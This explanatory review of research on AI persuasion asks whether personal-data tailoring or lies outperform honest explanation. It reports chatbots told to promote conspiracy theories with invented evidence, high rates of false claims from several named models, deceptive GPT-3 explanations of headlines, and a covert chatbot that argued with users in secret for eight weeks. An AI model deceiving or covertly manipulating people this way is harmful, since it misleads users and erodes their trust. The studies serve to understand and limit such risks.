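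Salvi and colleagues report that the odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher after debating GPT-4 with personal data than after debating a human without it. This is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If 50% of those who faced a human would have ended above some level of agreement, 81.2% higher odds raise that share to 64%. If only 10% would have, the share rises to 17%. A simpler analysis, which the researchers consider less suitable for a five-step scale, puts the average difference at 0.36 points, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.60. That is about 9% of the four points between the ends of the scale.

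Even this difference combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 data, so it doesn't isolate the gain from personalization. Without data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. That increase was only just statistically significant and rests on about 150 debates of each kind. Human debaters who saw the data did no better than those who didn't.

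The debate format may have enlarged the gain too. In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, so part of GPT-4's advantage with personal data may have come from not provoking this reaction. A parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine has no side to defend, unless the chatbot treats the conversation as a debate and puts her on the opposing side.

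*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misquotes the headline figure of 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. It also describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, which the larger trials don't support.

### Personal data in a nine-minute conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personal data adds to persuasion. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In each persuasive conversation, a model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants had to reply at least twice and could continue for up to ten turns. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, with no extra pay for staying longer. They rated their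 agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model how strongly the person agreed at the start and gave it the person's own written explanation of that opinion.
- They trained models further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
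- They had a model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, while a second model, trained to predict which reply would persuade best, chose among them with the same personal information in view.

Personalization increased the effect of a conversation by an average of 0.43 points across the three methods (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the effect.

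Conversation made a much bigger difference than personalization. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a static 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more than reading its message. The messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

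The 0.43 points measure the gain from giving the model information about a person beforehand, not the whole effect of tailoring, because the model also tailored its replies in the "unpersonalized" conversations. Suppose a man arguing with a model about nationalizing the railways types that his father remembers how bad the trains were under British Rail. A model with no other information about him can respond to that. After a few turns, it may have about as much information about his reasons as a model that was given them beforehand.

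The 3-point advantage of conversation doesn't isolate the value of answering people's reasons either, because nine minutes of conversation has room for many more facts than 200 words. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, information about the listener is worth one or two extra facts. Costello and colleagues' single tailored message kept about 79% of their conversation's effect, and the static messages here kept about 71% and 66%. The margins of error overlap, so we can't tell from this comparison whether tailoring helped their message keep more of the effect.

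Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two of the eight strategies, both did significantly worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In deep canvassing, the model drew out the person's views before giving arguments, and in moral reframing it connected the position to the person's moral values. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, scoring 2.3 points above the plain instruction, but it also made the strongest models less accurate. Listening did not persuade people by itself, but this doesn't test whether evidence works better when it answers a stated doubt, because a model that spends its first turns asking questions has fewer left for evidence.

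### Did conversation help at all?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from either conversation or customization. In May 2024, the researchers ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. In three groups, GPT-4 argued against the person's existing opinion, using a general message, a message based on information the person had given in the survey, or a six-turn conversation. In a fourth group, it conducted a motivational interview, giving no arguments of its own and encouraging people to find their own reasons for changing their minds.

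The treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The general message did about as well as the customized message and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration.

These results are consistent with the British ones on customization, since Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 2 points and would have missed a gain of 0.43. The two teams disagree on conversation, because Argyle and colleagues should have detected a 3-point advantage. Length could plausibly explain the disagreement, as their treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, while the British conversations averaged nine minutes. If conversation persuades mainly by giving the model time to present more evidence, a short conversation has little advantage over a written message full of evidence.

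Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the main argument their model gave each participant, then compared the summaries by meaning. The general and customized messages differed in wording, but their main arguments were largely the same. This helped the experiment by keeping the quality of the arguments constant. But someone who doubts those arguments won't be satisfied by a version that suits her age and party.

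Salvi and colleagues found no notable difference in style between the arguments GPT-4 made with and without personal data in their debates, and they think it may have chosen different issues to raise. If so, the largest gain in this research came from changing the reasons, and the null result came from changing the wording. This is a guess, and the two studies differ in many other ways, but an experiment could test it by giving the model the same data and telling it to vary only the reasons or only the wording.

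### Tests since 2025

Better models might make better use of personal data. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested GPT-4.5's appeals for cancer charities on groups of 658 and 642 people. Each person read six short social media posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with different characteristics. For example, an older religious conservative man might read an appeal meant for a young secular liberal woman.

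Personalized posts had an advantage in the second experiment, but the clear finding in the first was that posts aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse. GPT-4's messages showed a similar drop in 2023, when those targeted using false facts did only half as well as its general message. Anyone who targets with unreliable data therefore risks losing more than they would have gained with good data. Ten cents is also a very small sacrifice, so the results may not carry over to bigger ones.

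GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research on AI and political persuasion used models that predate the new generation of late 2025. *Successive Training Stages* is more recent, but it personalized the messages from every model it tested and gave general texts only to the control group, so it can't separate the effect of personal data from the effect of the models' arguments.

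Reviewers still disagree about how to read the evidence. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (2026) treats the newer findings as stronger than the early result that cast doubt on AI microtargeting, while *Sensed but Not Told* describes large studies on both sides. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly personalized its messages. Some of the disagreement is about what it means to say personalization "works," since a gain of 0.43 points is reliably above zero but small enough for a campaign to ignore.

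Microtargeting may work better with newer models if earlier ones were poor at predicting what persuades different groups. It can't add much if the best argument for a policy is the same for nearly everyone, because even a model that predicted each voter's response perfectly would then send them all similar messages.

### Consequences for the liar and the explainer

For political opinions, these results weaken the premise that an AI system persuades more people by starting from what each person already believes. A good general message gets most of the available effect. A ministry whose honest message has failed is unlikely to fix it by tailoring it to readers' ages and parties. Lacking a profile of every citizen is also a weak excuse for a ruler to lie. The trials suggest that such profiles would add very little to an honest message, so he should try writing a better one first.

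Honest explanation is also cheaper and less intrusive than it might have been, because a chatbot that lets people state their own doubts doesn't need records of their religion or voting habits. People can tell it what bothers them without disclosing anything else.

An average gain of 0.43 points from using personal data could come from a large benefit to a few people, such as 8.6 points for one person in twenty and nothing for the others. There was a hint of this pattern in the larger HPV trial. Those few people could matter more than the average to a ministry trying to reach the last doubters. But if they have unusual worries, the simplest way to discover those worries is to ask them.

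The fear that a propagandist could use our data to tailor persuasive messages to each of us looks exaggerated, at least for the models and methods that researchers have tried. He would gain far more from long conversations full of apparent facts, which require no personal data. Denying him that data would protect privacy but leave him nearly all of his ability to persuade. Small effects can still decide close elections, so a campaign may care about a gain of half a point that makes no difference to a health ministry's choice between honesty and lying.

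These trials don't settle whether explanation is enough. The models were assigned to persuade people of a position, and a one-sided case made entirely of true statements would have served that purpose. Many of the positions also depended on values as well as facts, and a voter can fully understand universal basic income and still oppose it. Chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories were correcting false beliefs, but people may shift their opinion of a policy by 10 points without understanding anything better.

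A ten-point shift may also be too small. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale still disagrees, and a ruler who needs her agreement may say that honesty has failed. But he would still have to show that a falsehood would have moved her further.

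## Does an honest explanation persuade as well as a false one?

In principle, freedom to lie can't make a speaker less persuasive, because he can always tell the truth when that works better. How much this freedom helps him depends on whether his conclusion is true. If a ministry invents deaths to convince people that a dangerous disease is dangerous, its conclusion is true, and an honest speaker could argue for it with true reasons. But if a ministry says that a vaccine has no side effects when it has some, an honest speaker can't defend that conclusion. He has to persuade people of something else, such as that the side effects are rare, and hope that this is enough for them to get vaccinated.

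### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers chose at random whether a chatbot would argue for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to lie for either side. In the other, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

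| Model | Instruction | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | May lie | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | May lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard | Be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May lie | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May lie | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | May lie | 20.9 | 18.5 |

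When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as far as it moved them away from one. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o gave him invented evidence.

Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut its effect by about seven points, or roughly two thirds, when it argued for a theory and its conclusion was usually false. The instruction made no detectable difference when the model argued against a theory and its conclusion was usually true. The researchers recruited the groups separately, so this comparison is a little less secure than one within a single experiment. Even so, it suggests that a ruler who lies in support of something true probably gains very little by it.

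The table gives more support to a ruler whose conclusion is false, but not enough to excuse him. His excuse requires lies to persuade better than the truth, and the lying chatbot moved people 11.9 or 13.6 points, compared with 11.0 for the honest one. Honest argument may also change people's minds more completely. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

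GPT-4o misled people even when it mostly told the truth. When it was supposed to promote a theory truthfully, it failed in about 15% of conversations, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie, although only about 6% of its claims in this experiment were clearly false, down from 23%. It seems to have relied on misleading truths. For example, a chatbot could accurately say that governments have paid for cloud seeding but leave out what the white trails behind aircraft are made of, and someone checking each sentence would find little wrong.

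The developer's choices also matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Among the three models that complied, Gemini had the highest share of false claims and persuaded the fewest people, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

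The true case clearly had more effect than the false one on what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The case against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. The case for it raised favourable posting by at most nine points, an increase that could be due to chance. Plato's Socrates needed citizens to retell his myth because he expected it to take hold only in later generations. But people may hesitate to post a conspiracy theory because it could embarrass them, and retelling an official myth carries less of that risk.

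### Short explanations of news headlines

Lies had a clearer advantage when explanations were only a sentence or two long. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of this feedback was deceptive. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

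Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts without an explanation did. Neither scoring well on a test of careful thinking nor distrusting AI reliably protected people.

Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that they appeared to support the verdict but didn't. One explanation in the researchers' collection said it was true that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand, because Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true of a company with no plans to expand. A listener can notice that gap without looking anything up, but she can't tell by logic alone that a valid argument starts from an invented fact.

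Part of the advantage of deceptive explanations may come from the five-point rating scale. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the honest verdict but three points towards the deceptive one. If people's first guesses are better than chance, deceptive explanations have more room to change ratings than honest ones do.

The finding also depends on whether the researchers labelled the explanations correctly. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), included trivia as well as headlines. Its table of examples marks an explanation that an aircraft's "black box" is painted matte black as honest and one that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This may be a slip in a single table, and the 2025 paper covers only the headlines.

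The two sets of experiments are compatible. Over several rounds of conversation, a chatbot can present more of the evidence for a true claim and answer objections to it. An honest explainer limited to one sentence can do neither, while a liar can write whatever sentence sounds best.

### Do false facts persuade better than true ones?

Persuasive chatbots are often inaccurate. In the *Levers* experiments on British political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web access rate 466,769 of the chatbots' claims for accuracy. The average score was 77 out of 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several ways of making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

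| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |

The chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, but their claims were less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

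These figures don't show that the inaccurate claims were what persuaded people. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than ten otherwise. Multiplying by the accuracy rates gives at least 15 accurate claims instead of fewer than eight, so people received more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of ones it can state reliably.

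To test whether false information persuades better, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the usual instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims, so inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

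Journalists have sometimes gone further than this evidence. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarized the research as showing that AI systems are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain was more careful, pointing out only that nobody had claimed inaccurate information was more persuasive.

A larger study of human and AI persuaders supports the view that quantity matters most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds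 to write 54 words.

When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims also helped persuade people. Slowing and shortening the replies may have changed more than the number of claims, so the experiment can't establish that the number of claims alone explains the result.

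Listeners hardly noticed which claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that he had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Listeners therefore give an honest speaker no credit for his honesty during the conversation.

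If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a liar has the advantage of never running out of claims. Suppose a conversation has room for 30. On childhood vaccines, where researchers have decades of evidence, an honest explainer can offer 30 true ones. The day after a shooting, he may have only five relevant facts, while a liar can invent another 25 claims. Officials are therefore likely to be most tempted to lie when they know least. Lies told then are also risky, because the missing facts usually come out later. An honest speaker can use the remaining time to stress how much is still unknown, as the chatbots did after the Trump shooting.

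Lin and colleagues also found that election chatbots were far less persuasive when told not to use facts, according to an AFP report in Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. In their experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, chatbots promoted candidates to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots that were free to use facts moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. In the United States, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, and one promoting Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points, according to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now.

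The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai (2025) explain in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that those promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in all three countries. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told AFP that the models probably reproduce their training data, since studies have found right-leaning content on the internet less accurate on average. We can't conclude from the American figures that inaccuracy made the pro-Trump chatbot less persuasive, because the two chatbots had different candidates to promote and different voters to win over. A ministry that tells a model to be accurate may still get inaccurate explanations, and the errors may all favour one side.

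### What honesty costs today and what it saves

An honest message can persuade fewer people in the short run if the truth is discouraging. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes research that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues conducted in 2021 with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openly describing a COVID-19 vaccine's negative features reduced people's willingness to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories.

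An official who is vague about bad news therefore loses trust without getting more people vaccinated. The experiments don't rule out that a confident lie ("this vaccine has no side effects") would have persuaded more people than either message. They also count every lost vaccination against openness, although someone who declines after learning of a real drawback may be making a reasonable decision.

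Openness doesn't always have this drawback. In a British trial of April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote messages meant to persuade people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The new versions set out benefits, risks and uncertainties instead. People found them no less trustworthy than the originals, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine, whom officials are most tempted to deceive, found them slightly more so. The trial measured trust in the message, which is only a step towards vaccination.

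*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are often wrong about what changed their minds, and they can easily justify a doubt they already had by blaming officials. Even so, a patient explainer could address the complaint that the message was incomprehensible.

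These studies concern open and vague messages. The closest evidence on lies that people discover comes from the conspiracy experiments. After a chatbot had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. The man who had become 99% sure about the spraying finished at 10%. Participants were given evidence as well as told about the deception, so we can't say how much of the fall came from learning that they had been misled.

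A lie told in support of a true conclusion may still persuade people after it is exposed. When the researchers corrected false claims that chatbots had made while arguing against a theory, people continued to disbelieve the theory. Similarly, if a ministry were caught inventing deaths, the public might still think the disease dangerous. But the ministry would have more trouble with its next announcement, because doubters would consider that it might be another well-meant lie.

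A lie may not reduce people's trust in the liar until they discover it. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who heard the case for their theory gained slightly more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it, and they rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger. But in the researchers' combined analysis of all four experiments, the chatbots that argued against the theories received better ratings, so the first experiment's result is uncertain. Neither result suggests that people punish a liar they haven't caught.

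### One emergency or many

Whether a lie pays therefore depends on how often the speaker will need people to believe him again. Suppose that in each emergency an honest ministry persuades 60% of doubters, while a lie persuades 70%. If people discover a lie, the ministry persuades only 50% from then on, even when it is honest. Let d be the chance that people discover each lie before the next emergency. A ministry that lies every time until someone catches it can expect to persuade this percentage in emergency number n:

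50 + 20 × (1 − d)^(n − 1).

If d is 50%, the lying ministry can expect 70% in the first emergency, 60% in the second, 55% in the third and 52.5% in the fourth. These add up to 237.5, compared with 240 for the honest ministry. The table shows when the lying ministry's total first falls behind, both for this lie and for one that persuades only 61%.

| Chance that people discover each lie | Lie persuades 10 points more than the truth | Lie persuades 1 point more |
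|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4th emergency | 2nd emergency |
| 10% | 17th | 3rd |
| 1% | 160th | 21st |

If there is only one emergency and only persuasion matters, any advantage is enough to favor the lie. With repeated emergencies, a small advantage soon disappears unless the ministry is very good at keeping secrets. The experiments suggest that a lie in support of a true conclusion belongs in the right-hand column at best. A lie in support of a false conclusion may have a larger advantage over a discouraging truth, and then the strength of the argument from trust depends on how likely the lie is to be discovered.

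A lie told to a whole population is likely to be exposed. If each of ten million listeners has an independent one-in-a-million chance of discovering the lie and publishing it, the chance that at least one will is above 99.99%. Real chances aren't independent, and some lies leave no evidence to find. But a general who deceives one deserter's company can keep the secret much more easily than a government that deceives everyone.

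Few emergencies require officials to persuade the public only once. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to ask people to return for more vaccine doses, and American officials reversed their advice on masks within about five weeks. The Danish researchers recommend openness because authorities will need the same people's trust for revaccination and for the next health crisis.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An official who relies on a falsehood may have to keep repeating it, and each repetition gives someone another chance to check it.

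The model assumes that trust never recovers, which makes lying look worse than it may be. It also assumes that the liar cares about later emergencies. A minister who expects to leave office soon can gain the ten points now, and his successor will face the public's distrust.

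## Can tailored explanation reach a whole population?

A tailored explanation reaches only people who agree to a conversation and spend several minutes on it, while a government's lie on the evening news also reaches people who didn't seek it out, including some who are only half listening. Most of the trials described so far paid people for their time. An AI system can hold the conversations cheaply, so whether it can reach everyone the lie would have reached depends mainly on whether people will talk to it.

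### Eight weeks of arguing in secret

A persuader could try to avoid asking for consent by slipping his argument into conversations people are already having. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 participants. Some were randomly given a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

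Eight weeks of secret argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone.

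The secret chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the subject, and many people may go eight weeks without discussing economic policy with an AI system. If secret arguments work as well as open ones, the result is consistent with about one user in eleven having heard one. But the secret arguments may have been weaker, since a chatbot that hides its purpose can't press a point for long. The experiment changed both exposure and method, so it can't separate these explanations.

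The study is also weak evidence about accurate explanation. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whether or not that view was correct, and opinions on economic policy depend partly on values. By contrast, someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe and gets an honest answer has chosen the subject. The evidence suggests that an honest ministry would lose very little by rejecting the secret method, which it would have to do anyway.

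### How many people answer?

Many people already ask chatbots questions. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the survey question is worded. About 65% say they see AI-generated summaries in search results at least sometimes. A ministry might therefore reach more people through the chatbots they already use than through one of its own.

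It would not control the answers, though. The same post reports an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users asked identical election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but if the same thing happened with vaccines, doubters would get slightly more doubtful answers.

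Few people respond when a chatbot contacts them first. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs AI canvassing for campaigns, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that the firm had sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterm elections and had over 35,000 conversations with voters. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 messages. The share of people who replied may be higher, because one voter can receive several messages. The figures come from the firm itself, which sells the service.

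The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. Running a chatbot for ten minutes costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on finding voters and getting them to talk.

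A chatbot's persuasive effect can last for weeks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people. A chatbot shifted their attitudes by 0.363 scale points immediately, and the shift was still 0.206 points five weeks later. But PsyPost's report on this research, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, says the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage limits the real-world impact of political chatbots.

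Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the stronger claim that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, so we should see the results if the systems worked as well as they do in studies.

But even a strong effect would be hard to see if it reached few people. Suppose 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and a fifth of them switch sides. The campaign gains 0.2% of the vote, and nobody could detect that in an election result without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The lack of visible effects is therefore consistent with both Simon's view and Tadepalli's. In Kalla's experiment the open conversation did change minds, but the researcher had again arranged for people to have it.

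Falsehoods also need an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the US midterm elections reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Campaigns and their supporters spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, most of them sponsored by Republicans, but Democrats won easily. The Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts, and some of the scenes were too absurd to believe. Still, a liar can pay to reach people without convincing them. A government with a national broadcaster can reach people much more easily than a foreign agent with fake accounts can.

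### What people think of a machine that contacts them

A ministry that sends a chatbot to people who didn't ask for it may also damage its reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to read a description of outreach from a political campaign on an issue they cared about and judge it. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade and whether it used a human or an AI chatbot.

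In both countries, people thought the attempt to persuade was less acceptable, less beneficial, and more threatening to their freedom to decide than the attempt to inform. They also trusted the organization less and were more inclined to avoid future contact. Using AI instead of a human had the same five effects.

The researchers also asked people how willing they would be to take part, and found that using AI did not consistently make them less willing. A ministry could therefore have about as many conversations using a chatbot as using human callers and still lose trust among the people it contacted. But the participants were imagining a political campaign, and they might be more forgiving of a health service, especially if they had contacted it first.

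The preference for information suits an honest explainer. *Just the Facts* found no detectable downside to telling the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them.

A ministry should also say openly what its chatbot is for, though this may make the chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment with 1,500 people, run in July 2026, in which a chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. However, the disclosure quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to conceal its goal, so people may have been reacting to the planned concealment as well as to the goal. In *Just the Facts*, a plainer warning that the AI would try to change people's minds did not detectably reduce its persuasiveness.

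### When the class teacher asks

The best evidence that a chatbot can reach ordinary people comes from Chinese schools. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and in urban and rural Anhui Province. Most Chinese families have to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for the domestic version and $183 for an imported one.

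The researchers randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual parents, which made parents in the comparison group less likely to hear about the chatbot from classmates' families. In 90 classes, parents could use a specially built vaccine chatbot for two weeks. In the other 90, they received usual care, meaning whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already under way. The analysis covered the 2,671 parents who completed the follow-up.

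| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate (before → after) | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |
| Knowledge score out of 10 (before → after) | 6.3 → 7.1 | 6.1 → 6.2 |

Most of the difference in the first row comes from appointments. By the end, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine. The chatbot made no significant difference to confidence in the vaccine or to willingness, which fell slightly in both groups.

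About three quarters of parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial, but hardly any had done so. Many of the questions they asked the chatbot were practical: 69% of users asked about age and eligibility, and others asked about cost, appointments and where to find the vaccine. The chatbot probably did more to help willing parents act than to persuade unwilling ones, though 89% of users also asked about safety and side effects. Many parents needed to know what the vaccine cost and where to get it, so a ministry that tried to raise the low vaccination rate by frightening them would have misunderstood the problem.

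Class teachers recruited 3,304 parents to the trial, 90% of the 3,659 whose daughters had not already been vaccinated or booked. Parents may find it harder to refuse their child's teacher than a stranger. Of the 1,603 parents assigned to the chatbot, at least 1,051, about 66%, asked it something. This took little of their time, as the median session lasted 2.9 minutes and most users logged in only once or twice.

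The trial compared the chatbot with usual care, so it can't show whether a leaflet with the same facts and a list of clinics, sent home by the same teachers, would have worked as well. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, leaflets raised parents' intentions to vaccinate at least as much as chatbots did, and parents left the chatbot conversations more often. Hou and colleagues found a rise in bookings, while Sehgal and colleagues found no rise in reported vaccinations. The two trials differed in country, price, outcome measure and how they recruited parents, so we can't tell why their results differed.

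### A new explanation for every claim

A ministry might need people's attention only once if a conversation about one falsehood taught them to recognize others. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, following 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed their judgements with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot argued with people who were wrong and reinforced the judgement of people who were right. Participants then judged new items without help.

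With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy at telling real news from fake rose by an average of 21%. But in the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start. The chatbot had corrected particular beliefs without improving people's ability to judge news on their own.

It is less certain that the chatbot made participants worse. Everyone in the study used it, so the decline could have come from boredom or harder items. The unaided tests also had only four new items each. Rani and colleagues had removed six of their original 55 items because the system misclassified them. Outside a study, nobody can remove the claims that a chatbot gets wrong, and people used to its help might accept its mistakes.

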